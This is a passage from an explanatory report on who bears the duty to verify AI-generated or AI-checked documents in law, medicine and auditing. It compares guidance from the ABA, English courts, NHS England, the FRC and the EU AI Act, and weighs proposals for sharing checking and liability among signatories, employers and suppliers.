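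The list also favours errors that are easy to prove, such as citations of cases that don't exist, over citations of real cases that don't support the point. Opposing lawyers in a hurry may well miss the unsupportive citations, as language models often did in Verma's test. Estimating a true error rate would require sampling filings at random, including ones nobody had complained about, and checking every citation against its source.

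## Who has the duty to verify

In law, medicine and auditing, the professional who signs a document is responsible for its errors, even if an AI drafted or checked it. The professions differ in how much checking they require and in what they expect of employers and software suppliers.

### Lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its advice on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct. It does not bind lawyers, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. Each state sets its own binding rules.

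How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The Bar Examiner calls uncritical reliance on AI output "almost certainly malpractice", but notes that the ABA found no single answer to how much review is enough. In one example from the ABA's opinion, a lawyer who has AI summarise many long contracts need not read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding its summaries accurate.

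The ABA didn't specify how large the smaller set should be. If a lawyer tests the tool on 30 contracts and finds no mistakes, the tool could still get nearly one contract in ten wrong (at 95% confidence), or almost 50 in a set of 500.

A more disputed passage allows "less independent verification or review" of tools made specifically for legal work, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with the tool gives good reason to rely on it. The Mississippi Bar copied this into its own Opinion 267, and an article in The National Law Review argues that both bodies are wrong. The critics have a point, because Thomson Reuters' legal model scored below at least three general-purpose models on contract scrubbing, so a tool made for lawyers isn't necessarily more accurate. Lawyers can also judge a tool only by the mistakes they noticed, which makes any tool look better than it is.

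English judges have been stricter. The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. In the second, the client had done the research with AI and the solicitor had used it without checking. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research. Under that rule, the K&L Gates lawyers could not have defended themselves by saying they didn't know an AI had produced their outline.

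The hearing focused on whether to start contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025). The court decided against it but referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had. The ABA likewise expects a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI and its supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure staff follow them.

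Both English cases were about citations, which anyone can look up. A figure in a contract is harder to check against an authoritative source, because the right number may be in an email or in the memory of whoever negotiated the price.

### Clinicians

The rule is simplest in medicine, where the clinician must review every AI-written note before anyone relies on it. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety* quotes advice from Australia's national safety commission that clinicians "are accountable for ensuring the accuracy" of what a scribe produces. It also quotes a health department document that says quality assurance "relies on clinicians reviewing scribe outputs".

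The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) gives clinicians an example of how to use an ambient scribe safely. In the accompanying *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025), the commission holds clinicians to their existing professional and legal obligations, while accepting that evidence of safety may lag behind the technology's adoption. It therefore relies on clinicians to catch errors, though it also warns them about automation bias, one of the main topics of its *Pragmatic AI guidance for clinicians*.

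Some authorities put duties on employers too. In June 2026, the Victorian Department of Health (2026) set requirements for health services that use AI scribes, including a review of their policies on privacy and health information. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital and regional leaders, makes users responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" a scribe's output. NHS England also expects hospital boards to train staff, consider automation bias and monitor the results.

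NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says hospitals should audit their notes continually and collect their own performance data, independently of the manufacturer. It also says that before buying, they should ask the supplier for evidence of how often its product makes errors or leaves things out. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that they have completed the paperwork.

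A supplier's duties also depend on whether its product counts as a medical device. On 29 July 2026 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, confirmed that some scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for review by a clinician". The clinician's review is therefore part of what keeps these scribes outside device regulation. A year earlier, NHS England had required any scribe that summarised consultations to have at least the lowest class of device registration, according to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors. Makers of medical devices must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Makers of the simpler scribes don't have those duties under device law, though they must still meet the NHS's clinical safety standard.

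An AI checker may count as a medical device, because products that support diagnosis or treatment are medical devices and a warning that a dose looks wrong could well count as supporting treatment. NHS England also wants suppliers to limit the risk that users will ask a scribe to identify missing parts of a consultation, especially if the scribe isn't registered as a device. This discourages doctors from using an unregistered scribe to check for omissions, which are among the hardest errors for them to notice and so among those where help would be most valuable.

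Suppliers generally leave the checking to the user. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that technology and insurance companies tell doctors they must check every summary or letter.

The duty to verify doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. NHS England describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted", with few court decisions to go by. A hospital trust has a *non-delegable* duty to its patients, which means it remains responsible for their care even when it pays a supplier to do some of the work. If no other party is clearly liable, or the supplier has too little insurance, the claim may fall on the trust. The trust can then try to recover the money from the supplier, which is much easier if their contract defines each party's responsibilities. A trust that writes its own note templates needs the contract to cover errors those templates cause.

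### Auditors

In the US, the PCAOB's standard on supervision, AS 1201, makes one partner responsible for the whole audit. The partner can ask other team members to help supervise but stays responsible for their work, and can't pass any of that responsibility to a software tool. How closely the partner must supervise depends on the risk of a material error and the skill of the people doing the work.

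The PCAOB amended its standards on audit evidence in 2024 to deal with technology-assisted analysis, such as software that searches every transaction for unusual items. It set the changes to apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they first cover the 2026 accounts. Auditors must evaluate whether the electronic information they receive is reliable, and must investigate the items their analysis picks out to see whether they reveal errors.

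The UK regulator, the FRC, has dealt with generative AI more directly. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the teams at audit firms that build AI tools and write the instructions for using them. The FRC made clear that auditors can't blame AI for a failed audit, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Ground News' *UK’s FRC Releases Guidance on Using AI Tools for Audits*. GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human* notes that the FRC wasn't responding to known audit failures.

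Unlike the medical rules, the FRC's guidance lets the amount of human review vary. A firm can review less if a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it, and should review more if staff write their own prompts or the tool often makes mistakes. The FRC illustrates this with two imagined tools.

The first tool summarises a company's board minutes to show auditors where to concentrate. The auditors must still read the minutes themselves, so the imagined firm accepts more errors from the tool than it otherwise would. That is reasonable only if an auditor who has just read a fluent summary will still notice what it left out. The FRC describes at length how to test a tool but gives no comparable guidance on testing the reviewer.

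The second tool reads all of a company's sales contracts and scores each one for the risk that the company has recorded the revenue wrongly. Auditors then test the contracts with high scores. Nobody checks the scores contract by contract, so the firm relies on the tool's performance in testing to predict how well it will work in real audits. Auditors have to stay alert for signs that the contracts with low scores are riskier than expected. An elusion test on those contracts would measure that risk directly.

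The contract tool is also supposed to refer uncertain cases to a person, which helps only if it can detect when it might be wrong.

The FRC suggests that firms consider reapproving a tool after an update that materially affects its performance, when problems appear, or after a certain time. That would address a weakness it found in 2024, when most of the largest firms reapproved a tool only if its owner noticed a change.

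### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Reviewers who are aware of this bias may still trust the system's output too much, and the article sets no standard for how many errors they should catch. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain uses of biometric identification, such as recognising a face.

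Most AI document review falls outside the article. The Act lists eight high-risk areas, which include employment, essential services and the administration of justice, but not checking contracts or auditing accounts. The Commission's non-binding draft guidelines of May 2026 exclude systems used by lawyers, because lawyers don't act "on behalf of a judicial authority", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The same research tool could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a lawyer does.

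Medical devices come under the Act by a separate route. A scribe that only writes notes is probably outside it, but a dose checker could be covered if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. Including a human reviewer wouldn't change that. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

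None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Employers now need only take measures to help staff learn about the AI they use, rather than ensure that staff understand it.

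### One wrong figure in three documents

Suppose someone types 50 instead of 5, an AI checker misses the error, and a professional approves the document. The table compares the consequences for a US lawyer, an English hospital doctor and a UK auditor.

| | Contract | Clinical note | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Price of $50 a unit instead of $5 | Dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Customers owe £50 million instead of £5 million |
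| Checking required | Depends on the tool and the task | Review of every AI output | Enough to make a material error unlikely |
| Who answers for the miss | Lawyer and law firm | Doctor and hospital trust | Partner and audit firm |
| Main question afterwards | Did the lawyer take reasonable care? | Did the doctor and the trust take reasonable care? | Did the auditor gather enough evidence? |

The doctor has the strictest instructions and perhaps the least time to follow them. The auditor can most easily miss the figure without being at fault, because an audit gives reasonable assurance, not certainty. If the company is so large that £45 million is immaterial, or the auditor did all the work the standards require, missing it may not be a failure. The company's directors, who prepared the accounts, are primarily responsible for the figure.

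Much depends on what the lawyer did before approving the contract. One lawyer might have compared the price with the agreed terms and misread a digit. Another might have signed because the software flagged nothing. The second was more careless, but the signed contracts look the same. In the FRC's examples, the auditor records how the tool was used and what further work its output led to, so an inspector could tell these two cases apart. A law firm or hospital that keeps no such record may find it hard to show that a reviewer was careful.

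The supplier is not in the table because its share of the responsibility depends mostly on its contract with the firm or hospital. If the contract makes the user responsible for checking everything, the supplier may owe nothing when its product misses an error it was meant to find.

### The case for one responsible person, and against

A named signatory gives the patient or client someone to hold to account. The signatory can look at the source, ask a colleague or refuse to approve the document. A professional body can discipline a person but not a program. Dividing the duty is risky because each party may assume another has checked, as people in teams seem to do.

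The opposing argument is that a rule can't make people good at a task they are known to do badly. Doctors in the simulated inbox missed about two thirds of the errors in AI drafts, and telling people they must justify their decisions had only a small effect in experiments. If most competent professionals would miss the same error, holding the one who happened to sign liable may compensate the victim but does little to prevent the next miss.

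The reviewer controls few of the causes of missed errors. The supplier decides how readily the checker flags errors, and the employer decides how many documents each person reviews in a day. In slides on regulating AI scribes in Australia, the health law researcher Megan Prictor says that leaving them unregulated because there is a "human in the loop" would put the obligations "almost entirely" on health professionals and patients. The alternatives she lists are a light-touch category of device and full registration. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the supplier's instructions. A supplier could therefore protect itself by writing instructions that no busy reviewer can follow in full.

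Economists who study liability often argue that it should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. By that test, who is responsible depends on the error. If an AI scribe regularly confuses two drug names, its maker can fix the problem once for every clinic, while thousands of doctors would each have to catch it themselves. But if a patient takes an unusual dose for a good reason, the doctor may be the only one who knows.

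A supplier that is liable for missed errors but not for false alarms has a reason to flag almost everything, which would leave reviewers with far more flags to dismiss. Any penalty for misses would therefore need to come with a limit on false alarms.

A named signatory doesn't have to pay for a missed error alone. In the UK, an individual partner signs the audit report by name, but the Companies Act 2006 adds no personal civil liability for signing. People know whom to question, and the firm normally pays. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a person can be named as responsible without having to pay for every miss.

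### Ways to share the checking

One way to divide the work is to have the signatory check every high-stakes detail against its source and leave the rest to sampling. High-stakes details would include drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses in a clinical note, and the parties, sums and dates in a contract.

Judging by the census of AI-written notes, such a list would cover roughly 56% of errors. About 148 of the estimated 265 distinct errors involved medication or allergies, the patient's name or sex, missing diagnoses or invented dates. The list would still miss some serious errors, such as the omission of weight loss and fatigue from one draft in the Californian pilot.

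The employer would take on the sampling. A hospital that has kept the recordings could compare them with a random sample of signed notes, which NHS England's advice on continual audits seems to allow. Earlier estimates range from one serious error in 150 signed notes to one in 28. A sample of 300 notes would contain about two such errors at the lower rate and about 11 at the higher, enough of a difference to tell the two rates apart fairly well. At ten minutes a note, checking the sample would take 50 hours. The hospital would learn whether its reviews were working, but the check would not help patients whose notes were not in the sample.

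Suppliers would publish their miss rates, but a single percentage would be of little use because it depends so heavily on the standard the reviewers apply. Buyers would need results from a common test, with misses and false alarms listed separately for each type of error. Suppliers would also have to repeat the test whenever they changed the underlying model. NHS England already tells hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

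None of this works unless reviewers have time to review. NHS England's July letter makes clinicians responsible for checking every output, but it also promotes scribes as a way to "create capacity for additional appointments". If a clinic uses all the time a scribe saves to see more patients, doctors will have to check notes between appointments or after hours. An employer that wants notes checked could set aside a fixed time for each one and count it as part of the appointment.

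Under this arrangement, a doctor who missed a wrong dose would still be responsible, because doses are on the list. If the error was somewhere the doctor had no duty to check, the hospital would be responsible and could claim against the supplier if the product had performed worse than its published rate. Professional regulators and insurers would first have to accept that a signature no longer means the signatory has checked every line. The FRC has moved towards this with its contract example, in which it doesn't expect the auditor to recheck every contract.
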